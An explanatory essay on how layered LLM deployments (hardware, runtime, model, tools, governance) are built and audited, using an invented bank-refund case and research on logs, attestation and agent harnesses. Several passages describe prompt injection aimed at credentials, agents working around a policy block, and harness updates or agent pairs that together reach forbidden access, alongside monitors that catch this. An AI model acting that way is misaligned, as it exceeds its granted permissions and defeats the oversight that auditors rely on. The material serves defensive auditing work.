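# Layered architectures for deploying large language model systems, and how to audit them

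## The layers of a deployed system and the questions an audit asks

A large language model on its own is a file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to calculate what text is likely to come next. To answer customers or move money, it needs processors to run on, software that feeds it requests, programs that carry out the actions it proposes, and rules about which actions it may take. Engineers usually arrange these parts in layers. Each layer has its own job, and other parts of the system reach it only through a defined interface, which is the set of requests it accepts and the answers it returns.

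Five layers cover most deployed systems. The hardware layer consists of the processors, memory, network and firmware that everything else runs on. The runtime layer is the serving software, which loads the model, groups requests and produces tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The model layer contains the trained weights and the version name, system prompt and settings they are offered with. The tool-orchestration layer turns model output into actions. The governance layer contains the policies, approvals and permissions that determine what the system may do, and the records of those decisions.

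An audit tries to determine, usually afterwards and often from outside, what a deployed system did and whether it was allowed to. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can work out whether the system followed its rules and, if it didn't, who is responsible. A system is auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this, and auditing means reconstructing events from that evidence.

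### One refund, from request to payment

Suppose a customer tells a bank's assistant that the bank charged a $240 fee twice, and asks for one back. The assistant looks up the account, calls a payment tool and pays the wrong person. This example is invented, but banks are moving towards letting AI handle payments. PYMNTS's *Banks Shift AI From Chatbots to Autonomous Money Movement*, a trade-press report, describes payment agents that make authorisation decisions in under 200 milliseconds.

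The message arrives at the harness, the program that calls the model in a loop and passes on its tool requests for execution. The harness adds the system prompt (the bank's standing instructions to its assistant) and a description of each tool the model may request, then sends everything to the model.

The bundle reaches the runtime layer first. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, processes a request. The engine gives the request an ID, records its arrival time, splits the text into tokens and puts the request in a queue. A scheduler picks the requests for the next step. The engine joins their tokens into one long sequence, with masks that prevent each request from using another's tokens, and copies it to the graphics processor. The processor runs the sequence through the model's weights and produces a score for every possible next token. The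 engine uses these scores to sample one token per request, following settings such as temperature, which controls how varied the output is. It repeats this until the reply is complete and turns the tokens back into text.

The model sends the harness only a proposal. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for the Claude models. It emits a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, and other code runs the tool. So the harness performs the account lookup, then sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the lookup result. The model responds with a second tool request, to pay $240 to a specified account number with the reason "duplicate fee".

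The governance layer takes effect at a gateway, a checkpoint where software can record or refuse the call before the payment tool runs. *Understanding Cedar policies*, from the documentation of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, contains a rule for a very similar tool. The rule permits a refund when the user is "John" and the amount is under $500, but neither condition concerns who gets the money. The gateway denies any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it. In sample code for the same tool, AWS tests the rule with a $750 refund for a defective product, which the gateway should deny.

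The bank in the example has a rule of this form, with the assistant's user name in place of John. The $240 payment meets both conditions and goes to a stranger. The tool reports success, and the model tells the customer the refund is on its way.

When the customer complains, nobody yet knows where the fault arose. The lookup may have returned another customer's record. The model may have received the right record and copied the wrong number from it, or a note in the account file may have influenced its output. The payment tool may have mistranslated a correct number. Each of these faults would be behind a different interface.

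| Layer | Takes in | Hands on | Usually hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Program code, weights, arrays of numbers | Scores for the next token | Which firmware and software it loaded; whose request the numbers belong to |
| Runtime | The text of a request and its sampling settings | Generated text | Which other requests shared the batch; which machine did the work |
| Model | System prompt, conversation, tool descriptions, tool results | An answer or a tool request | Why this output came out; which weights stand behind the version name |
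| Tool-orchestration | A tool request from the model | A call to a bank system, then its result to the model | The tool's code and credentials; failed attempts and retries |
| Governance | A user's identity, a proposed action and its arguments | Permission or refusal | Who wrote the rule, who approved it and on what grounds |

The boundary between model and tools limits what can be seen from either side. Anthropic explains that the model receives only a tool's description and result, never the code behind it. Anthropic also runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, where a single request from the bank's software can trigger several searches before a response comes back. The bank plays no part in running these tools, though it can read in the response what ran.

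### Five questions about the refund

An auditor who takes up the complaint has to find out which system ran, what it received, what it did, who allowed it, and whether the record is trustworthy. Nian and colleagues propose a similar list of five elements that a defensible verdict must contain. They write the verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit, c the context in which it occurred, ν the finding "comply" or "violate", r the responsible component or chain of components, and σ the guarantee that protects the record. They argue that a verdict missing any of these is either incomplete or untrustworthy. Their list does not include the system's identity as a separate element, though for a language model this is often the first thing in doubt.

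An auditor can establish *which system ran* from the three lower layers. The model layer should supply the version name, system prompt and settings in use on the day of the refund. The runtime layer should supply the serving software and its configuration, and the hardware layer, where the equipment supports it, a signed statement of what software it loaded. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) works through a similar invented case, in which a bank's assistant recommends a mortgage product that the underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. The investigators need to know which fine-tuned version was serving that channel at the time, which prompt templates and generation settings were active, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. According to the paper, this information is scattered across experiment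 trackers, configuration files, build logs and email threads in many current deployments.

*What it received* is easiest to answer from the harness, which assembled every bundle sent to the model. For the refund, the relevant item is the lookup result. If it already contained the stranger's account number, the fault lies in the lookup or the data behind it. If it contained only the customer's, the more likely source of the error is the model or the payment tool. The runtime layer handled the same text and could confirm it, if somebody configured the serving software to keep it.

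An auditor uses the tool-orchestration layer's log to find out *what the system did*. An entry stating only that the payment tool ran and succeeded would be true but nearly useless. Nian and colleagues call such an action covered but not recoverable, because the log contains the call but omits its arguments. The log should also include failed attempts. In their example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent sends a changed version after a human approves. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get round the policy. The model's message to the customer is evidence of very little beyond what the customer was told.

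To answer *who allowed it*, the auditor examines the governance layer. A gateway record can show that a particular rule permitted a user's call, but it will not normally show who decided that the rule needed no condition on the recipient. The rule in force can also differ from the written policy. In the AWS example, the stated requirement is "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below $500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

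Public documents describe what agents do more fully than how their actions can be stopped or contested. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers, documents and engineering notes about agent systems. Of these, 40 clearly showed how tool calls were handled and 37 clearly showed monitoring traces. Only 6 made clear when a person or policy could stop an action, and 1 showed how anyone could contest it. They chose sources rich in technical detail, and companies may have controls that they do not describe publicly.

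*Whether the record is trustworthy* is the only question that cannot be answered from a layer's own records, because whoever runs the harness can usually edit its log. An auditor has to rely on protection added to the records or compare records held by different parties. For instance, the bank's payment ledger is independent of the records kept by the assistant's software. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed protected records so that later changes would be detectable.

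Sometimes an audit cannot reach a verdict. Suppose the bank has a policy that refunds go only to the account that paid the fee, but its log leaves out the receiving account. An auditor then cannot tell from the log whether a refund complied. Nian and colleagues call such a policy undecidable from the record. They also prove, in a result they admit is not deep, that if no relevant entry contains a field the policy depends on, adding more entries of the same kind will not help.

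### Logs, traces and audit trails

The bank probably has plenty of records of that afternoon. Most of them will have been made for someone other than an auditor.

A debugging log is a list of events that developers record to find faults in their own software. They know the code, and they can tolerate gaps because they can often run the program again. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for data about running software, points out that a single event doesn't show how it relates to others.

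A trace records one request through all parts of the system, and a span records one step in it. Each span has a duration and a place in a hierarchy, so an engineer can follow the refund from the customer's message through the lookup to the payment and see how long each step took. The people who keep the service running usually read traces to check the general health of the system, and a sample is enough for that. According to OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, a guide for engineers, keeping 1% of traces or fewer often represents a busy system very accurately, though the guide makes an exception where regulation prohibits dropping data.

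Sampling could discard the refund's trace. One common method decides at the start of a request, from its ID number alone, whether to keep the trace. If it keeps 1% of traces, there is a 99% chance that the refund's trace will be gone when the customer complains. Another method waits until the request is finished and keeps traces with errors or long delays. The wrong payment raised no error and took no longer than a correct one, so this method would keep its trace only if someone had set it to keep every trace that contains a payment.

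An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events and decisions, kept so that someone else can check what happened and who allowed it. NIST, the US standards institute, says in its glossary that the record must be sufficient for a reader to reconstruct and examine the events around an operation from its start to its result. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, adds that the trail must be independently verifiable. Ojewale and colleagues want the trail to include approvals and waivers as well as technical events, and to be protected so that later changes can be detected.

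A gap in an audit trail is a defect even if nothing went wrong that day. ApeiroRA, a reference architecture for cloud infrastructure, requires software providers to guarantee that audit logs are complete. It notes that OpenTelemetry does not guarantee that every audit event reaches storage. So a bank cannot turn its tracing system into an audit trail just by storing the output for longer.

Who reads a record matters as much as how complete it is. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on agent records, notes that the party reading a trace in an audit is often not the party that produced it. It also finds that protection against later modification is the least developed feature of the work it covers. An auditor of the refund needs policy versions and permissions. The customer may need to know only what action concerned her, what authority was claimed for it, which organisation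 is responsible and how to have it corrected, as Shi and DiFranzo suggest for affected people generally. Responsibility for producing the trail is also divided. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) expects agent developers to build the logging system, and deployers, the organisations that use the agent under their own authority, to configure and protect it.

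### Other ways of counting the layers

Published descriptions divide the same systems into layers differently, depending on their purpose. *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (Huang, 2026) also lists five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Huang runs the chipmaker Nvidia and is describing an industry and its investments, so power stations get their own layer, while the payment tool, the gateway and the bank's refund rule would all fall somewhere within "applications".

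*A Layered Architecture for Developing and Enhancing Capabilities* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses three layers (model, inference and application) to help developers decide where to implement a new ability. The model layer includes the training data and process. Writing prompts belongs to the application layer, so the bank's system prompt would be in a different layer from the model. If two suppliers define the model layer differently, an auditor who asks both for "the model layer records" could receive a training history from one and a version name with a system prompt from the other.

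"Runtime" causes more confusion than any other term. Many writers use it for the agent's own software, most of which belongs to the tool-orchestration layer. Chase (2025), in *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses*, uses it for software that lets an agent's run resume after an interruption or wait for a person, but admits that the boundaries are blurry. Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, propose a "Runtime Core" for financial firms that controls access to models and tools and keeps the audit log. *Agentao* (2026) describes a "layered runtime architecture" that also calls the model from outside. The Singapore Government's *Abstract Architecture for LLM Application*, which labels components rather than layers, uses "runtime" for the whole environment in which a model is used, as opposed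 to the one in which developers fine-tune it.

"Runtime logs" in the bank's contract may therefore mean either queue times and token counts from a serving engine or tool calls and approvals from a harness. The bank should find out which kind it will get before it needs to trace $240.

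## Choosing where to divide the system

The bank could build its assistant as one program on one server, holding the harness, the payment tool, the bank's passwords and the log, and for a small trial that might be the sensible choice. Builders divide a system because they expect to replace some parts sooner than others, or to need fifty copies of one part and two of another. They also want the other parts to keep running if one crashes, and to keep passwords away from code that a model has written. Sometimes a part is separate because another team or company already runs it.

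Most of these are also reasons to let less information across a boundary, and an auditor usually wants more.

### Hiding decisions and checking every request

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways to divide a small program that produces an alphabetical index of lines of text. The conventional design follows the flowchart, with separate modules to read the text, rearrange the lines, sort them and print them. Every one of these modules depends on how the text is stored in memory. The alternative confines the storage details to a single module, which the others call to get, say, the third character of the second word. Programmers who later changed the storage format would have to rewrite every module in the first design but only one in the second.

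Parnas advised listing the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and designing each module to hide one of them from the other modules. Programmers call this information hiding. It partly suits an auditor, who wants to know who is responsible for what, because Parnas defined a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram". But an auditor may also need a detail that no other module needs, and information hiding gives a builder no reason to expose it. Parnas counted it as a design error, for example, that one module guaranteed the order of its results, since the other modules could have worked without that guarantee.

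Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out principles for controlling who may use what. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, and to have a reliable way to identify who sent each request. They were wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone may have withdrawn the permission since. The bank's gateway should therefore check each payment even if it allowed an identical one a minute ago. A maintenance script that reaches the payment tool by another route would defeat the gateway.

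Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege gives each program only the permissions it needs. They pointed out that this helps audits because, if someone misuses a permission, investigators have fewer programs to examine. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

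### How Anthropic split one container into three parts

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering article from April 2026, describes a system that its builders divided only after the undivided version caused trouble. Managed Agents is a hosted service that runs agents on long tasks for customers. At first, Anthropic put everything for a session into one container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The container held the harness, the session log and the sandbox where model-written code runs. Because these parts shared a container, the engineers had no interfaces to design between them, and the agent could edit files directly.

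When a container failed, the session was lost. When a session got stuck, the engineers could watch only a live stream of events, in which a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and an offline container all looked the same. To tell them apart, an engineer would have had to open a command line inside the container. Because the system was undivided, that container often held user data too, so in practice the engineers could not debug it.

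Anthropic separated the session log, the harness and the sandbox, and defined a few calls between them. The harness runs a command in a sandbox with `execute(name, input)`, which returns a string. If no sandbox exists yet, `provision({resources})` creates one. The harness records each event in the session log with `emitEvent(id, event)`, and `getEvents()` reads a selected part of the log, such as the events just before a particular action.

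If a sandbox fails, the harness receives an error, as it would from any failed tool, and passes it to the model. The model can then request a retry in a new sandbox. If the harness fails, `wake(sessionId)` starts another, which fetches the log with `getSession(id)` and resumes from the last event.

The split also changed where credentials are kept. In the single container, model-written code ran alongside the credentials, so an attacker only had to plant text that led the model to read its own environment. Anthropic moved the credentials for external tools to a vault outside the sandbox. A proxy fetches them when the agent calls a tool, and the harness never receives them. Anthropic could instead have issued credentials with narrower powers, but that would have meant guessing what a model could not do with them, even as models keep improving.

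According to the April article, Anthropic handled code repositories differently: it used a repository's credential while setting up the sandbox and added it to the local settings of Git, the version-control program. An auditor would want to test whether code in the sandbox could read the credential there. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), published in June, describes repository credentials as being kept in the vault too.

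The change made replies start sooner for customers. Previously, every session had to wait for a container to start, even if it never ran any code. Now the model can start work at once, and the harness requests a sandbox only if the task needs one. The median time to first token (the wait before the first piece of a reply appears) fell by about 60%. The 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by over 90%. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for how much faster its engineers now find faults, though that figure would interest an auditor more.

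The harness contained the kind of decision that Parnas wanted to hide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could take in, so Anthropic added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did not end tasks early, which made the resets useless, and engineers could remove them without changing the log or the sandbox.

A week after Anthropic's article, OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) announced a similar separation between the harness and the environment where code runs. OpenAI gave similar reasons: protecting credentials, surviving the loss of a container and running more work in parallel. The fact that two companies chose the same split is fair evidence that it helps builders, but weaker evidence that it helps auditors, whose needs are not among OpenAI's reasons. There is less agreement across the field. *Externalization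 in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent systems, finds that independently developed harnesses address the same concerns, such as sandboxing and human oversight, but isolate execution in different ways. Some run each task in its own sandbox, while others rely on graduated permissions.

Components drawn separately in a diagram may also run on the same machine. *The next evolution of the Agents SDK*, as posted on OpenAI's developer forum, explains that the harness and sandbox can run together or on separate machines, and recommends separating them for better isolation. An auditor should ask which arrangement the bank chose. It also matters who holds the log. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) describes a private beta in which customers run the whole service, including the session history, on their own machines with the same core programming interfaces.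 The same diagram can therefore describe a deployment where the customer keeps the log and one where Anthropic keeps it.

A stable interface can still be proprietary. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Managed Agents to Simplify AI Agent Deployment* quotes a company founder, Weilun Chen, who objects that the service locks customers into Anthropic's format for recording an agent's steps. Chen wants a public standard for these records, and an auditor who has to compare records from several suppliers might want one too.

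### Causes that stay behind the interface

Anthropic describes the session log as an append-only record of every model call, tool call and result, sufficient to reconstruct a whole run. The service keeps the log unless the customer deletes the session, so an auditor cannot count on finding it. Even a complete log may not show what the model read before a particular decision, because the harness may cut, summarise or rearrange past events before passing them to the model.

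The split probably also moved the privacy problem to the log instead of solving it. Engineers no longer need to enter a customer's container to see what happened, but a log of every tool result will contain any customer data the tools returned.

The `execute` call hides more, including what kind of machine is on the other side. The harness sends a name and some text and gets text back, so builders can replace the sandbox freely. But suppose the bank's payment tool sits behind such a call, pays the refund and crashes before replying. The harness records an error, and the model may try again. The customer would then get two refunds, while the log would show one failure and one success.

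In spring 2026 many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes in Claude Code and two related products. The API, which developers use to call the model directly, was unaffected. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the account of one change. On March 26 Anthropic began clearing the model's older reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Because users saw only the answers, it was hard for them to tell whether the harness was discarding text or the model had got worse.

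Anthropic's own tests missed all three problems. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were using different builds from the public, that the clearing bug appeared only in stale sessions, and that the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Working from outside Anthropic, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from doing research before it edited code to editing first. Her records were good enough to establish that something had changed, but Anthropic was better placed to find out why because it knew what it had released and when.

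A boundary can hide a large share of what agents read. *CoAgent* (2026) reports that S-Bus, a system that infers what each agent has read from its traffic with tools, could not see 74% of the agents' reads on a set of software-repair tasks, presumably because agents often reused information already in their prompts. The figure comes from one system and one kind of work, but an auditor who treats a gateway log as a complete record of what an agent knew could be badly wrong.

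### Parts that pass alone and fail together

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives an example of what database researchers call write skew. Two agents write to a shared log and draw on a budget of $100,000. Agent A can spend $45,000 or nothing, and Agent B can spend $60,000 or nothing. Each agent sees only its own part of the system. If both decide to spend at the same moment, each acts within its rules and each amount fits the budget, but together they spend $105,000.

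The log now contains two accurate entries, and an auditor who checks them separately will pass both. The overspend appears only when someone adds them up. Even then, it is hard to say which agent is responsible, because neither broke a rule it had been given. The fault lies with whoever let them spend from one budget without a check on their combined spending.

An auditor may also need to know which agent acted first. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to replay existing agent records through a program that checks rules about sequences of events. The records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action. Such records were not enough to check a spending limit, which applies to everything spent so far.

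In Sterling's design, the agents can only make proposals, and a separate component that sees the whole budget decides on them by running a fixed checklist. If A's proposal arrives first, this component approves it, leaving $55,000. It then refuses B's $60,000 and logs the refusal with the rule that the payment would have broken. Each decision produces exactly one log entry, in order. Sterling proves that the design preserves the declared rules whatever the agents propose, but the system would enforce a badly written rule as written. The proof also relies on the harness to record outside events faithfully, and a person with authority over the system can still commit a change that breaks a rule.

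Alternatively, an agent can lock a shared item before reading it. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends this, at least where a wasted model call is worse than a missed chance to collaborate. With the budget locked, B could not read the balance until A had finished. However, an agent that fails to get the lock drops its operation, and an auditor will learn of this only if the system logs it.

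Without such protection, collisions are easy to produce. In an *S-Bus* (2026) experiment, four agents wrote to the same entry in a shared store and silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials. The experiment was designed to cause collisions, so it doesn't show how often they happen in ordinary use. But the paper also says that common multi-agent frameworks don't determine which agent may write to shared data.

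The parts of a single agent can clash in the same way. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) studies harnesses that update their own memory, prompts, skills and tools. In its example, one update adds Bob to a group that may use the company's bank accounts, and another adds a new account to the accounts the group may use. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

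To find real cases, they ran each task in four versions: with the original harness, with each of two updates alone, and with both. They kept only the pairs in which the first three versions were safe and each update alone left the agent as useful as before. In a simulated banking environment, 22 of 157 such pairs (14%) failed when combined. The rate was 2 in 11 on a second benchmark and 19 in 1,243 on a third, so the rate depends heavily on how closely the tasks are related. They also found 18 failures that occurred only when three updates were combined, though each update and each pair was safe. All the tests used one fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, and a stronger model might fail less often or differently.

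Testing every combination of component versions soon becomes impractical. With three kinds of component and n versions of each, there are 3n² + n³ combinations of two or three components. Ten versions of each give 1,300 combinations, and twenty give 9,200. Zhang and colleagues instead built a monitor that checks only the combinations an agent is using, just before an action takes effect. It cut the failure rate to at most 1.27% while checking between a fifth and a third of proposed actions.

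*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that can't reach a forbidden goal separately may reach it together if the goal requires two abilities at once and each agent has one of them. At the bank, one agent might be able to register new payees and another to approve payments to registered payees, so together they could pay anyone. The mathematics is deliberately minimal and doesn't show that such failures are common, but it does rule out the popular inference that a system must be safe because a team has tested and approved every part.

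### Checks that need the whole task in view

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) asked which layer of a network should ensure that data arrive intact. They considered a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The disk may misread the file, either computer's software may garble it in memory, the network may lose part of it, or a machine may crash halfway. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these threats, so the program would still have to read the finished copy back from the second disk, calculate a checksum (a short number that changes if the data change) and compare it with the original's. Once it does this, the network's guarantees no longer affect whether the result is correct.

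They generalised this into the end-to-end argument. A lower layer cannot fully provide a function that requires the application's knowledge to work correctly. A partial version in that layer may still improve performance. For example, if a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives whole about 37% of the time, and a file of 500 messages less than 1% of the time. Some checking inside the network would avoid many retries.

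One of MIT's networks verified a checksum on every hop between gateways, so programmers assumed that their data were safe. But the checksums did not protect data inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes for about every million it handled without causing any checksum to fail. The errors corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old printed listings by hand.

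For the refund, the argument implies first that nobody should treat a tool's report of success as proof that the refund was correct. Saltzer and colleagues make the same point about delivery receipts. Confirmation that a message arrived is of little use to an application, which needs confirmation that the receiving program acted on it. The bank also needs to know whether $240 reached the account that had paid the fee twice. The gateway receives the proposed payment, the payment tool receives an account number and the harness receives the customer's complaint. The check requires all three, plus the fee record and the ledger.

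The argument also explains the double refund. A lower layer can discard the duplicate when it sends a message twice, but when an application repeats a request, the layers below treat the repeat as new. If the model asks for the refund again after an error, the payment system cannot detect the repetition unless the harness labels both requests as belonging to the same refund.

The end-to-end argument still leaves a need for checks at the boundaries. A program can resend a damaged file, but the bank may not be able to recover money sent to a stranger. A check after an irreversible payment can only detect the loss, so the bank needs a gateway that can refuse the payment beforehand. The original argument also concerned endpoints working to complete the transfer. Rickard, in *The End-to-End Principle in System Design*, notes that Clark returned to the subject in 2000, when many people on the internet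 no longer cared about each other's interests. The 1984 paper had already allowed for one such case, in which a network might encrypt all traffic to stop a misbehaving program from leaking information. An agent that has read an attacker's text is similar to that program, so the bank cannot rely on it to check itself.

A check at one boundary cannot replace a check at another. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that an agent can do unauthorised damage inside a sandbox that works perfectly, and that approval rules cannot contain a program that has escaped its sandbox. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) observes that serious failures often cross several boundaries, for example from a malicious web page into a tool call and then into another agent's memory. It recommends analysing the whole path a failure takes across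 these boundaries.

Someone at the bank therefore has to see across the layers, which partly undoes the separation. An intruder who compromised a reviewer with full access could reach every layer. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that any mechanism shared by all users is a potential path for information between them. The bank can reduce the risk by sending the reviewer copies of a few fields and granting no credentials or power to change anything, but it then has to choose those fields before it knows what will go wrong.

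### What each boundary gains and hides

A boundary is most useful where the parts it separates change at different times, need different permissions or fail in different ways. If one team always changes two parts together and both hold the same data, dividing them mostly adds calls between them and another place to lose evidence. The table gives the main options for a system like the bank's, and its last column lists the minimum an auditor of the refund would need.

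| Boundary | What it gains | What it hides | Record that must cross it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: everything in one container | Direct file access; no interfaces to design | Which part failed | A copy of the event log, kept outside the container |
| Hardware and runtime | New processors without new serving software | Which firmware and software the machine loaded | A signed statement of what it loaded, with the machine and time |
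| Runtime and harness | A change of model or serving software without rebuilding the agent | Which model version and settings produced a reply | Request ID, model version and settings for each call |
| Harness and session log | Runs that survive a crash; debugging without entering the sandbox | How the harness cut or rearranged events before the model read them | The exact input to each model call |
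| Harness and sandbox | Contained failures; sandboxes only when needed | Why a command failed, and whether it took effect first | The command, its result, its start and end times, and the files it changed |
| Sandbox and credential vault | Passwords out of reach of model-written code | Which credential the proxy used, and for whom | The credential's name (never the secret), the user and the session |
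| Harness and payment tool, through a gateway | One place to refuse a payment | What the tool did after the gateway approved | All arguments, including the recipient; the rule applied; a refund ID; the ledger entry |
| One agent and another | Separate teams can build and run them | Their combined effect on a shared budget | Every proposal and refusal, in order, with the balance before and after |

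## Proving which hardware and software ran

The hardware layer can supply a record that is harder to fake than the harness's log. Through a process called attestation, some processors can sign a statement of what software they loaded, using a key that the manufacturer puts in the chip. Neither the bank nor the cloud company that rents out the machine can normally extract this key.

### What the hardware can record and stop

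An operator can learn a lot about a machine without reading anyone's messages. Meta's technical paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes a service that runs AI features such as message summaries on sealed-off machines. On the computers that host the service, Meta records new processes, hardware changes, network connections and remote logins, as well as the graphics processors' temperature, power draw, memory use and utilisation. In the refund case, records like these could establish which machine was busy that afternoon and which other machines it contacted.

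The controls at this level are just as coarse. A machine can be configured to start only software with a valid signature, and an operator can cut its network connection or withhold a key it needs. Nobody can use the hardware to allow a refund to the right customer and block one to a stranger, because both involve the same arithmetic on slightly different numbers, and nothing in the processor marks which number identifies the account that paid the fee.

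### Remote attestation, step by step

The general scheme comes from *RFC 9334*, published by the IETF, the internet's main standards body. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier compares the evidence with a policy, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to deal with the attester. In one example, a bank's system refuses to transact with a machine not known to be in a good state. In Meta's service, the WhatsApp app on a phone acts as both verifier and relying party.

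When the machine starts, a security processor inside its AMD chip calculates a hash of the first software to load, including the firmware and the core of the operating system. A hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can, in practice, make a different file with the same checksum. Each piece of software then checks the hash of the next before running it, up to the application.

When a phone connects, it sends a nonce, a random number used only once, which the machine has to include in its report. Otherwise an operator could save a good report, load altered software and send the saved report again. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft standard, uses the same method to tie evidence to the current check.

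The machine then creates a new key pair for the connection, and the security processor signs a report. The signature covers the start-up measurement, the firmware versions, the nonce and the public key. If the signature did not cover the public key, an attacker in the middle could forward a genuine report from a sound machine and attach a different key.

The phone traces the signature back to an AMD root key stored in the app. It confirms that the nonce and the public key belong to this connection and that the firmware is recent enough. It compares the measurements with a list of published versions and checks that Meta has not revoked the version in use. If any check fails, the phone does not connect.

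The phone sends a message only after a match, and encrypts it so that no other machine can read it. A model's owner can protect its weights in the same way, by sending them encrypted and releasing the key once the report has passed. Attestation then controls access as well as recording what ran, because a machine with the wrong software cannot decrypt the weights.

An auditor who reviews the refund weeks later cannot use a new nonce to check what ran that afternoon. The auditor can still check the signature on the old report, but needs the original nonce, the time and the request ID to connect the report to that afternoon, so the bank has to save these with the report. The auditor also needs to know whether the software could have changed after start-up. Meta loads the application once and has to restart the virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) to replace it.

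### Graphics processors and the cost in speed

A signed report would be of limited use if an administrator could log in afterward and read or alter the data. Confidential computing prevents this by running a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, whose memory the processor encrypts. The rest of the machine, including the software that manages it, cannot read or change what is inside. The model runs on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to extend to them as well.

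NVIDIA's recent GPUs can start in a confidential mode and sign a report of their own. In Meta's service, the protected virtual machine compares this report with reference values from NVIDIA, then opens an encrypted channel to the GPU if they match and shuts down if they differ. Meta acknowledges that its H100 GPUs encrypt neither their own memory nor the links between them, but argues that the packaging and the speed of the links make tapping difficult. NVIDIA's later Blackwell GPUs do encrypt the links.

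*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models on the same machine with confidential computing on and off. With well-tuned software, turning it on slowed a large model's text generation by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With one common serving program as shipped, a smaller model on a single GPU slowed by 34% to 39%. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10% to 13%.

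The GPU's arithmetic hardly slows, but each instruction that the main processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer over the encrypted channel. In a test with vLLM, the serving engine from the refund example, each step of text generation involved about 185 such instructions and took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by recording the instructions once and having the GPU replay them as a unit. In a simplified test with 181 instructions per step, replaying them cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

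In the test that lost 39%, the GPU was also idle while the main processor copied each new token back. The GPU's power draw fell by only about a fifth, from 687 to 543 watts. An auditor who estimated how much text a machine had produced from its electricity use would therefore get the wrong answer.

*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) also traces the losses to the link between the protected virtual machine and the GPU. Matrix multiplication on a B300, another Blackwell GPU, ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly steady loss of throughput on the older H100. The larger of the two models could also reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests than it handled without protection.

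Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. They did not measure how long attestation and start-up take. Their figure of 1% to 3% is what skilled engineers achieved with particular models, but a bank that installs standard software could easily see ten times that.

### Apple's public log of software

A device needs a list of the measurements it should accept. If the company that runs the service keeps this list private, it can add the measurements of altered software and every check will still pass. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac and makes its list public.

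Apple publishes measurements of all the code in each release in an append-only log, from which nobody can remove an entry without detection. It promises to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry, along with tools for examining it. For each request, the user's device encrypts the prompt, the choice of model and the settings together, and makes the key available only to machines whose attested measurements match a release in the log. Load balancers along the way cannot read the request. Apple could still write a release that leaked messages, but devices would not send requests to machines running that release until it was in the log. Researchers could then find the fault and show that Apple had published the release.

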